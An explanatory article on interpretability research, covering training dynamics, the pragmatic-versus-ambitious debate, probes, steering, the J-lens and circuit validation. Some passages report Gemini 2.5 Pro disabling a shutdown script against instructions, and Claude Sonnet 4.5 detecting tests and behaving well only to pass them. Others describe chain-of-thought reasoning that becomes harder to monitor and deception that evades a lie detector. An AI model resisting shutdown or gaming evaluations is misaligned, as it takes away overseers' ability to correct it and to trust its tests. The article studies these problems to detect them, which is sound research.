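Attribution connects training examples to the finished network but shows little about how the network changed during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that researchers who study only the final weights can mistake a leftover from early training for an essential part. In the Quanta interview, she gives the example of image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Those neurons look important, but the networks performed better when researchers prevented them from forming during training.

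The timing of changes during training can provide evidence that the final weights can't. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together. Saphra and her colleagues found that a language model that fills in missing words developed an internal structure immediately before it improved quickly at difficult grammar. Ablating a structure in the finished model gives less specific evidence, because the damage may come from the structure's interactions with other parts. But a structure and an ability can also appear together because of a shared cause, and Saphra acknowledges that causal claims require experiments.

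Different training runs of text classifiers had produced distinct clusters of models that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. Earlier checkpoints helped test whether the worse cluster simply contained slower models that would eventually catch up. They showed that some models did move to the better cluster, while others moved deeper into the worse one.

The network that learned clock addition is another example. According to a course page from Bau Lab, Nanda and colleagues divided its training into three phases. The network first memorised the training sums, then built its Fourier method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed them. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only near the end, so someone watching accuracy alone would have missed the method being built. Cammarata's neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" is a similar case in a language model.

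Lee and colleagues found that training before a skill appears can greatly affect how well a model learns it. They trained one model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained on code then solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26. Attribution scores for the arithmetic steps predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in both models, but they couldn't explain the difference between the models because they covered only those steps.

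### Who has the data

Text matching requires the complete training text. Influence functions also require the weights, which researchers use to calculate a gradient for every example. To apply MAGIC to a whole training run, researchers must be able to repeat the run exactly, with the same random start, data order and optimiser settings. Studying how a mechanism forms requires checkpoints, preferably from several runs. Saphra uses the differences between runs to test whether a structure and a behaviour are connected.

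Of the developers mentioned here, the Allen Institute for AI provides the most complete access. It publishes the data from every stage of OLMo's training, and its earlier *Dolma* (2024) corpus contains 3 trillion tokens. The MultiBERTs and Pythia projects publish checkpoints. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for MAGIC, TrackStar (another approximation to influence functions) and other methods. This saves researchers much of the engineering, but they still need the training data.

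For many models, only the developer can trace outputs back to training data. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI declined to say how it built the training dataset. Saphra says that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Without such access, it is hard to check a developer's claims about which data influenced a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Outsiders without the data could not run the other methods.

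## Explaining only what a given purpose requires

None of the methods described so far has produced a complete explanation of a large language model. Some researchers have concluded that this should no longer be the goal, at least for now. One group argues that partial explanations already answer useful questions. A more sceptical group doubts that any explanation short enough to read could capture how such a model works.

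### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the change partly to progress in AI. Researchers can now directly study behaviours that older models didn't show, such as recognising that they are being tested. But these behaviours often involve long written reasoning and repeated use of outside tools, which most existing methods handle badly.

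The team was also disappointed by the results of ambitious work, including its own. Autoencoders still leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away, and ablations are hard to interpret because other parts of the network compensate. Networks designed to be readable remain too expensive at the scale of the most capable models. The team thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good on problems with a measurable result, though it doesn't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop trying.

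To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers look for a "proxy task", a task they can score on a current model that resembles a problem they expect with future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Reducing an autoencoder's error is a poor proxy task, because nobody knows how small the error must be before the autoencoder becomes useful. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve measures like this error. He found it more productive to ask what researchers could do with autoencoders.

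Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but still miss any deception that the model plans more carefully.

### Two explanations that stop early

The team's rule is to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the network. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut the model down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that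 shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

This is useful for judging whether the model was pursuing survival for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, since a firmer instruction might also have worked on a model that resisted for some other reason. It does not show how the network weighed the two instructions.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, studied what a language model learns from training in step-by-step reasoning. They compared a model's predictions before and after this training, token by token. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model goes back to reconsider. When given the "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well. This suggested that the original model could already backtrack and that training mainly taught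 it when to do so.

To test this, they let the original model write the text and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. This partly explains how training changed the model's outputs, without identifying any neurons or circuits. But it doesn't explain how the trained model detects when to backtrack, which is the part it had to learn.

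### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim, in the long term, to fully understand networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

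One of his reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that affected real people and computer systems. Investigators of such incidents need to know why a model acted as it did, and its written reasoning may not show this.

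This complicates DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest method. Reading the chain of thought was enough to form a hypothesis about Gemini, but this will fail more often if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Researchers would then need to look at activations even for modest purposes.

The two teams also differ about how closely to tie research to measurable tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during a project. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers explored for a month or two before they found anything they could test. DeepMind's team prefers to check after two weeks. It thinks Lindsey's team can explore more freely because that team has early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover.

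### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) are more sceptical. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which many weak interactions produce patterns that are hard to find by studying the parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it.

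Their most specific argument is that an explanation short enough to keep in mind probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can remember takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If the paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The details that a summary omits are often rare cases, where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

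Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument about Go. It is a persuasive argument against expecting a one-paragraph explanation, but less persuasive against a long one. An encyclopaedia is useful even though nobody can remember all of it, because readers can look up the part they need. Some networks are also much simpler than their weights suggest, such as the one that learned clock addition. Whether language models are more like that network or one that plays Go is an empirical question.

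Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's results, which they consider almost worthless so far. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of sentences, they found a different pattern. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed responsible for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

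Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they call representation engineering. They note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the parts may matter more than any one part. Researchers can use these patterns to monitor a property, or to strengthen or weaken it, without tracing a circuit. In practice, this is close to what the pragmatists do. The two sides disagree about whether the rest of the field's work was worth doing. DeepMind's team sees "genuine partial progress" in it, while Hendrycks and Hiscott see almost none.

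*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford page, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems which people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. The reply overstates how much people built, since nobody designed the mechanisms that training produces. The comparison with biology is stronger on how easily researchers can observe the system. David Bau, a researcher at Northeastern University, says in Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in minutes but struggle to make sense of them all.

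### Reading one property with a linear probe

If someone only wants to know whether a certain property is present, a linear probe is often enough. It takes the network's activations h and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding the results, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged.

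Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons whose average activations for text about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), which define a direction in three-dimensional space. It helps to subtract the average for other text, which might be (0.2, 0, 0.35). The difference is (0.6, 0, 0), which shows that the third neuron is, on average, equally active whether or not the text is about cats. A simple probe can use this difference as w. With b = −0.3, w·h + b is zero halfway between the two averages and positive for activations closer to the cat average.

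Probes take little compute to run, which makes them attractive for monitoring. The probe in DeepMind's comparison with autoencoders detected harmful intent almost perfectly. But that accuracy shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it, a distinction Bau draws.

The two-neuron network that computes |x − y| shows that a probe can recover information the network doesn't use. The activation of neuron A minus that of neuron B is exactly x − y, so a probe with weights of 1 for A and −1 for B could always identify the larger input. But the network's output is A + B, which doesn't depend on this difference. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 would change the probe's reading without changing the output.

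### Subtracting the signs of a test

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by steering, which means changing the activations along that direction and observing the output. In the simplest form, they subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt to get a vector v, then replace an activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

Anthropic used steering before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent. This was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass, not because it had become perfectly behaved. Lindsey's team built a vector from a single pair of prompts, which Nanda paraphrases as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour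 rose to about 8 percent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of work behind them.

The experiment makes a good case for partial understanding, because it corrected a misleading test without anyone knowing how Claude recognises tests. Some doubt remains about the 8 percent, because changing activations can disrupt a model in other ways. Google DeepMind considers it a central difficulty to show that behaviour changed because the suspicion of a test was removed and not because of a side effect. Several of the vectors Anthropic tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring out the misbehaviour. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help measure the side effects, but it wouldn't show what rate to expect in ordinary use.

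### Turning activations into words

Other methods turn activations into words without anyone choosing a property in advance. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The J-lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to write, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate a matrix

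J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is that token or any later one. Each derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the residual stream at the final layer. The researchers average over tokens and 1,000 prompts, then calculate

softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The model's own unembedding matrix W turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the list of the most probable words.

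The average is meant to separate a concept from the use the model makes of it in a particular prompt. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and the activity that represents this makes it more likely to write "8". In most other contexts, the same activity would make it more likely to write "spider", so "spider" appears in the readout.

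In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with an equally strong pattern for "ant", and Claude answered "6" instead of "8". In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" while asking for the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. If Claude had stored a separate copy of the country for each question, one edit could not have changed all four answers.

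The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic, only a few dozen concepts fit in it at once, and they make up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude's ability to solve multi-step problems fell almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. They also changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

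The edits are much better evidence than the readouts alone, because a word could appear in a readout without the model using it. But they show only that something after the edit turns "ant" into "6". They don't show which weights do this or how "webs" led to "spider". They also leave out most of the activity, including whatever kept the model writing in Spanish.

The lens also has technical limits. It covers only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activations can be written as many different combinations of words. The researchers limit how many words they combine, and admit that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. Averaging can also hide an effect that changes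 sign. In the small |x − y| network, the derivative of the output with respect to x is 1 at (5, 3) and −1 at (3, 5). These average to zero, though x affects the output in both cases.

An improved version called the J++ lens addresses some of the noise. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It recovers the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat this preliminary result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

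Some other tools describe what an activation means in whole sentences. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description. The J-lens avoids part of this problem because it applies a fixed formula and can't make up a narrative. But people still have to interpret the list of words it produces. Anthropic uses these readouts in safety audits to look for suspicions and intentions that a model doesn't state, and a word like "fake" could fit several explanations.

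### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values each time the program runs. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He expects full understanding to help most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be concealing its aims.

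He also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. If people know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding is falling behind capability, which would make relying on these methods riskier with each new model.

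Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious research. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so there is plenty of room to improve, and weaker tests can show progress in the meantime. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John used 26 attention heads and didn't cover the MLPs. Circuits in sparse models explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is only one of the 64 numbers that make up a head's output. He concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

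A commenter on the essay doubts that "full understanding" is achievable. No person could remember all the detail in a large model. Looking up only the relevant part, as in an encyclopaedia, doesn't solve this, because to be certain of the answer, someone would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter asks why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if people settle for answers that are merely more reliable. This objection weakens Gao's goal more than his reasons for pursuing it, because incomplete understanding can still be useful, just as someone can learn a lot from a debugger without proving that the program has no other bugs.

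Another commenter gives a reason why simple readouts may stop working over time. Once developers use a signal to correct a model, they create pressure toward a model that still has the problem but no longer triggers the signal. Deeper understanding may withstand this better, because researchers could find and fix the cause of the problem. Yogesh worries more about incentives within the field. If interpretability has to do better on every task than methods that need fewer resources, researchers will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it taught them anything about the network.

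### Predictions that could settle the disagreement

If DeepMind's team is right, methods that succeed on current proxy tasks should usually work on later models too. Researchers could test this by choosing a procedure, such as building a steering vector from one pair of prompts, and applying it unchanged to each new generation of models. An occasional failure wouldn't matter much, but repeated failures that results on the proxy tasks didn't predict would support Gao.

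The argument from complexity implies that short explanations miss more as networks grow. Researchers could test this by limiting explanations to a fixed length and measuring how well they predict the behaviour of increasingly large models on rare inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott should expect accuracy to fall even as the methods for finding explanations improve. If accuracy stayed high, their comparison with the weather would look much less convincing.

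Gao predicts that better tests and steady improvement on them could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He expects building that model to teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. If researchers instead had to start almost from scratch with each model, a full explanation of a small one would be much less useful as a step towards explaining a large one.

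A contest could directly compare the practical value of the two approaches. One team would get a detailed circuit for a model's behaviour, and another would get probes, steering and the chain of thought, with the same time and computing power. Both would predict which new inputs the model would fail on before anyone ran it on them. Gao and colleagues made this kind of prediction when their circuit for closing brackets led them to expect mistakes on long nested lists. To score answers about faults that don't show up in ordinary outputs, the organisers would have to plant the faults themselves, as in the hidden-goal game.

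## How to tell whether an explanation is correct and complete

Proposals for unfolding a network differ most on what counts as evidence that an explanation is right. Integrated gradients have to satisfy axioms. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the network's activations, a circuit has to reproduce the network's outputs while everything else stays fixed, and a parameter decomposition has to remain accurate when an adversary restores the discarded pieces. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it matters what each test can miss.

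### Two neurons that do the same job

Suppose the input X is 0 or 1, neurons A and B each copy it, and the output is the larger of the two copies. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal, but removing both fixes the output at 0. Someone who removes only one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Someone who looks for a small circuit will make the opposite mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to show that A alone reproduces every output, and so does B alone. Asking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are tied, and each omits half of the mechanism. The way out is to change one neuron at a time in both the network and the candidate circuit, then compare the results. These are the outputs for X = 1, where a neuron outside the circuit stays at 0:

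| Change | Full network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every row. If the network had three copies of the input, removing them one at a time would no longer be enough to detect an incomplete circuit, because a circuit with only two of them would also match every row. Switching on the third copy while X is 0 would reveal the omission, because the network would output 1 and the circuit would output 0.

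### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy in its backup heads, which take over when researchers remove the heads that copy a name. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured such redundancy exhaustively for small groups of neurons. It started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after researchers remove 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91, so the chosen group matters. The demonstration doesn't show whether the model needs all 18, or whether a different group would do as well.

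Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models because a computer can test all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of 12 neurons. The questions took two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France (the intermediate answer) and then to Paris. Yavuz overwrote the 12 neurons with the activations they had when the model answered only the first step (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

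Changing the model's answer rarely required the full group. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model's confidence was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect came from disruption alone, because activations from an unrelated question also typically removed most of the model's preference for the right answer.

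A group of neurons can pass the usual checks without holding the relevant information, as a separate experiment shows. Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference, and the effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant background that the model relied on.

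### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

A network may have several explanations that pass every test if several groups of neurons can do the same job. Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that different circuits, interpretations and ways of matching an algorithm to the network all met the field's criteria.

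Larger networks have a similar problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that the result also depends on the size of the parts that make up the circuit. Circuits made of whole components stayed consistent between inputs but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied between inputs.

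Makou and colleagues reply that circuits that look different can work the same way. In their main task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They searched automatically for circuits in five Pythia models (open language models, here with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The 75 resulting circuits differed in their connections, but connections that the search found only with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

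They think the differences come from the search. It deletes connections one by one, and when two routes can do the same job, small differences in the data determine which one it keeps. Scoring circuits loosely can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

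*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are versions of one mechanism. Having several interchangeable explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or steer a model. It is a more serious problem if a company has to file an explanation with a regulator and can pick the one it likes best.

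In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this without knowing either interpretation, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compare activations. If two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble its own variant more than it resembles the other network only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

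On sentences like the one about Mary and John, scores between models in the same family averaged 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, while scores between the two families averaged 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had found the same split. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva took the list of parts that don't matter from those earlier studies, so any mistakes in the list could affect the scores.

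### When the translation does the work

Researchers often test an explanation by writing it as an algorithm with intermediate values. They copy one of these values from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. A single neuron rarely holds the value, so they train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's values.

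Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can't show which algorithm a network uses if the map can be any reversible function, because under fairly weak conditions every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell the inputs apart, and that some setting of each layer's activations could produce any given output.

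The two-neuron network for |x − y| shows how this can happen. One false explanation is that the network "finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller". A map applied to the two inputs can compare them and label the larger one. If the "larger" value in (5, 3) is replaced with the 9 from (9, 1), the map translates the result back to the inputs (9, 3), and the network outputs 6. The false explanation also predicts 9 − 3 = 6. Its prediction is right whenever the replacement is larger than the other input, but it wrongly attributes the map's comparison to the network.

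Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tested the Mary and John task on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the map was flexible, the proposed algorithm still predicted the effects of the swaps with 100 percent accuracy.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't compare two numbers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, so their success depends on what the network has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores such a value non-linearly, although some values need several dimensions.

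*Parasite Features* (2026) weakens this reply by showing that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features, which makes the network appear to use a value that it doesn't. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps avoid some of these errors but miss meaningful representations in harder tasks.

Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It shows that a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their trained maps did work on held-out examples, though, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. With little extra work, researchers can guard against it by fitting the same kind of map to a random network and reporting the difference in accuracy.

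### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Random networks are also a useful check on sparse autoencoders, as they were on heat maps in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some trained and some with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models had similar interpretability scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

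A likely reason is that text already has structure, and a random network preserves much of its input. The word "boat" has its own embedding even in an untrained network, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "boat". The feature is easy to describe, but it shows nothing about what the network has learned.

The result doesn't mean that the features of trained models are worthless, since very different features can have similar average scores. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely comparing against random networks. Changing a feature and observing the output, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, also gives information that an average interpretability score doesn't.

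Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If its features are the network's real units, they should appear in both runs. Transcoders and parameter decomposition have done poorly on this test.

Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret for some features than for others. Two autoencoders could each cover the circle of dates with four evenly spaced latents, with one set rotated 45 degrees from the other. The closest latents would have a similarity of only 0.71, where 1 means identical, even though both runs describe the same circle. Agreement is also limited evidence, because both runs may learn "begins with e, but not elephant" if the sparsity penalty favours it.

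### Networks with known answers

The most direct way to evaluate a method is to apply it to a network whose mechanism people already know. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, then turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates.

One method for comparing networks gave high scores to pairs that used the same algorithm. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The method could therefore recognise related algorithms as well as identical ones. Outputs alone would hardly have distinguished the 600 networks, because all of them were at least 96 percent accurate.

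Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by running them on models with a known one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorised list. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model, and the tests found differences in both the circuits' structure and their function. This makes it more credible that the 75 circuits for repeated sequences worked alike, although the tests could still have missed a small difference.

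Mechanisms that people build into a network by hand are usually tidier than those it learns. If a method can't find a hand-written sorting routine, it probably doesn't work. Even if it finds the routine, it may still fail in a large model where many mechanisms share the same weights.

The MIB benchmark lets researchers compare circuit-finding methods. According to Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, performs best on average, and other gradient-based methods are competitive. This ranking helps people choose a method, but even the best one may find incomplete circuits.

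### A trillion subsets

Yavuz could test every subset because there were only 12 neurons. A network with 40 parts has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, subsets. Testing them all at a million per second would take 13 days. With 60 parts it would take about 36,500 years, and GPT-2 small has even more parts, including 144 attention heads.

A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. There are far more than a trillion ways to order 40 names, yet a computer can sort them almost instantly. Complexity theorists study whether a similar shortcut exists for finding circuits. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines one version of the task as finding the smallest part of a network that can behave like the whole. The whole network always meets the behavior requirement, so the difficulty lies entirely in making the circuit small.

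In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that understanding a circuit remains computationally hard even without many of the other obstacles researchers face. They also prove that the task is "inapproximable", so settling for a nearly correct answer doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out that many proposed uses of neural networks depend on whether circuit discovery is feasible. Sun and Toneva cite this work as a reason to look for small models that can stand in for large ones.

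These results concern the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a comparable result from 1992, when Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output can classify a set of examples correctly. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Yet people train far larger networks every day, because the networks and data they care about are not the worst case.

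The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. An engineer can check whether training worked by measuring the network's errors on new examples. A researcher who has found a 30-part circuit has no equally simple way to check whether a 20-part circuit exists.

The smallest circuit may not be the right goal. In the network that takes the larger of A and B, the smallest circuits contain one neuron and leave out the backup. Practical methods are faster because they don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network, so doubling that number makes it take about four times as long. In an exhaustive search, adding just one part doubles the number of subsets to check.

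### A translation that few people could read

A correct explanation may still be unreadable. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) translates a trained network into a logic program, a list of if-then rules that a computer can run. It starts at the last hidden layer and learns rules that predict the output from that layer's activations. It then learns rules that predict each condition in those rules from the layer before, and repeats this until the rules reach the inputs.

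One network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has six hidden neurons, and the program that describes it has six rules, which are easy to follow. The output is 0 if a certain neuron in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372. That happens if a neuron in the first hidden layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746, which happens if both inputs are 0 or both are 1.

But the program grows in proportion to the network's size. At one rule per hidden neuron, GPT-2 XL would need 307,200 rules for its MLP neurons alone. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 853 hours, and most rules would make sense only in combination with others. Trieu and Son acknowledge that such programs may be hard to inspect by eye.

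The translation is exact only in the ideal case. On one test problem, the network was 96.3 percent accurate and its program 94 percent. On a harder one, the figures were 91.9 and 83.4 percent. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies, but this doesn't show whether the program and the network give the same answer to each input. On the first problem, their answers could differ for as many as 9.7 percent of inputs.

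A program too long to read can still be useful. On the harder problem, the rules suggested that only a few of the 128 hidden neurons mattered much, so Trieu and Son trained a new network with ten hidden neurons. It was 92.1 percent accurate.

### AI agents as writers and checkers

Researchers increasingly have AI systems write explanations and check them. Heap and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because the automatic scores often failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one. The descriptions may even have been accurate, but the pipeline measured whether a feature could be described, when researchers had hoped to find out whether the network had learned anything worth describing.

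High accuracy can mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and an AI judge using its description correctly classifies 95 percent of the passages where it is active and 95 percent of those where it is not. Only about 2 percent of the passages the judge flags will activate the feature. A test with equal numbers of passages with and without the feature active would not reveal this.

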